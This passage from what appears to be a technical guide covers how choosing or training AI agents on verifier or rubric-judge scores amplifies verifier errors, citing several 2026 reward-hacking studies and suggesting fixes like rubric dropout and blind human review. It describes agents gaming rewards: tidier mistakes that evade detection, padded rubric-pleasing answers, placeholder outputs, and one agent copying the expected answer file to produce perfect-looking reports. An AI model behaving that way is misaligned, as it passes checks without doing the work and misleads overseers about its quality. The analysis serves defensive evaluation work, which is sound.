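Suppose a new prompt corrects 14 of 400 verdicts but makes four correct ones wrong. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time, so the new prompt is probably better overall. But if all four new errors concern filter steps, the new prompt may be worse on those steps, and the team should label more of them before deciding. The team should also run the old prompt twice to see how many verdicts change by chance.

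### Selecting or training agents on the score

Using the verifier's score to choose or train agents makes the verifier's errors more common. Suppose 5% of an agent's attempts are wrong in a way that always earns the top score. Among 16 attempts, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%. A system that picks the highest score will often have to choose between a correct answer and a wrong one with the same score.

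Training has a stronger effect because it changes the agent. The verifier from the first section flagged 12 of 20 failed steps. Suppose 15 of the failures were untidy and five were tidy, and all 12 that it flagged were untidy. Training on the verifier's score could teach the agent to make tidier mistakes, so that only three of the 20 failures were untidy. At the same detection rates, the verifier would then catch only two or three of the 20. Its pass rate would rise from 85% to about 95%, although the agent would still be right 80% of the time.

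*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge used in training with three stronger models, on answers to medical and science questions scored against rubrics. With a weak training judge, the reward kept rising after the stronger models' scores had levelled off. In medicine, the share of criteria newly credited by the weak judge that all three stronger models judged unmet rose from 39% to 65%. With a better training judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

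A better judge did not solve the problem of incomplete criteria. When the three models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and about 9% concerned being correct or leaving things out.

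The three models aren't a substitute for human experts. They may have preferred the original answers partly because they penalize padding, as Lukassen and colleagues found other 2026 judges do. But the trained model's answers also contained more incorrect claims, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Other studies show similar patterns:

- Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that the training judge's score on health questions climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell.
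- *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) found the problem with program checks too. Superficial responses, such as placeholder text, grew from 4.5% to 40.1% during training.
- Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that a total rubric score can rise while the scores for some aspects of quality fall, so a team should track each criterion separately.

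*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but the study included no dedicated test for this kind of exploitation. Average response length grew from about 1,900 tokens in its legal tasks and 2,400 in its financial tasks to about 4,900 in both, whichever verifier the researchers used.

Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's score by up to seven points for the largest model but did not stop the decline. Dropping similar criteria together helped further. If a rubric states one requirement twice and each copy is dropped independently with a 50% chance, the requirement still counts 75% of the time.

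People need to check fresh, high-scoring outputs throughout selection or training. Old labels won't cover a shortcut the agent has just learned, and a random sample may contain few examples of it. Reviewers should grade the work blind and also read some trajectories. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that produced two perfect-looking financial reports by opening the expected answer file and copying it. If the verifier's score keeps rising while human grades stay flat or fall, the team should stop training and repair the verifier.

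Even if people check 100 randomly chosen high-scoring outputs and find no failures, the Wilson interval still allows a failure rate of almost 4%.
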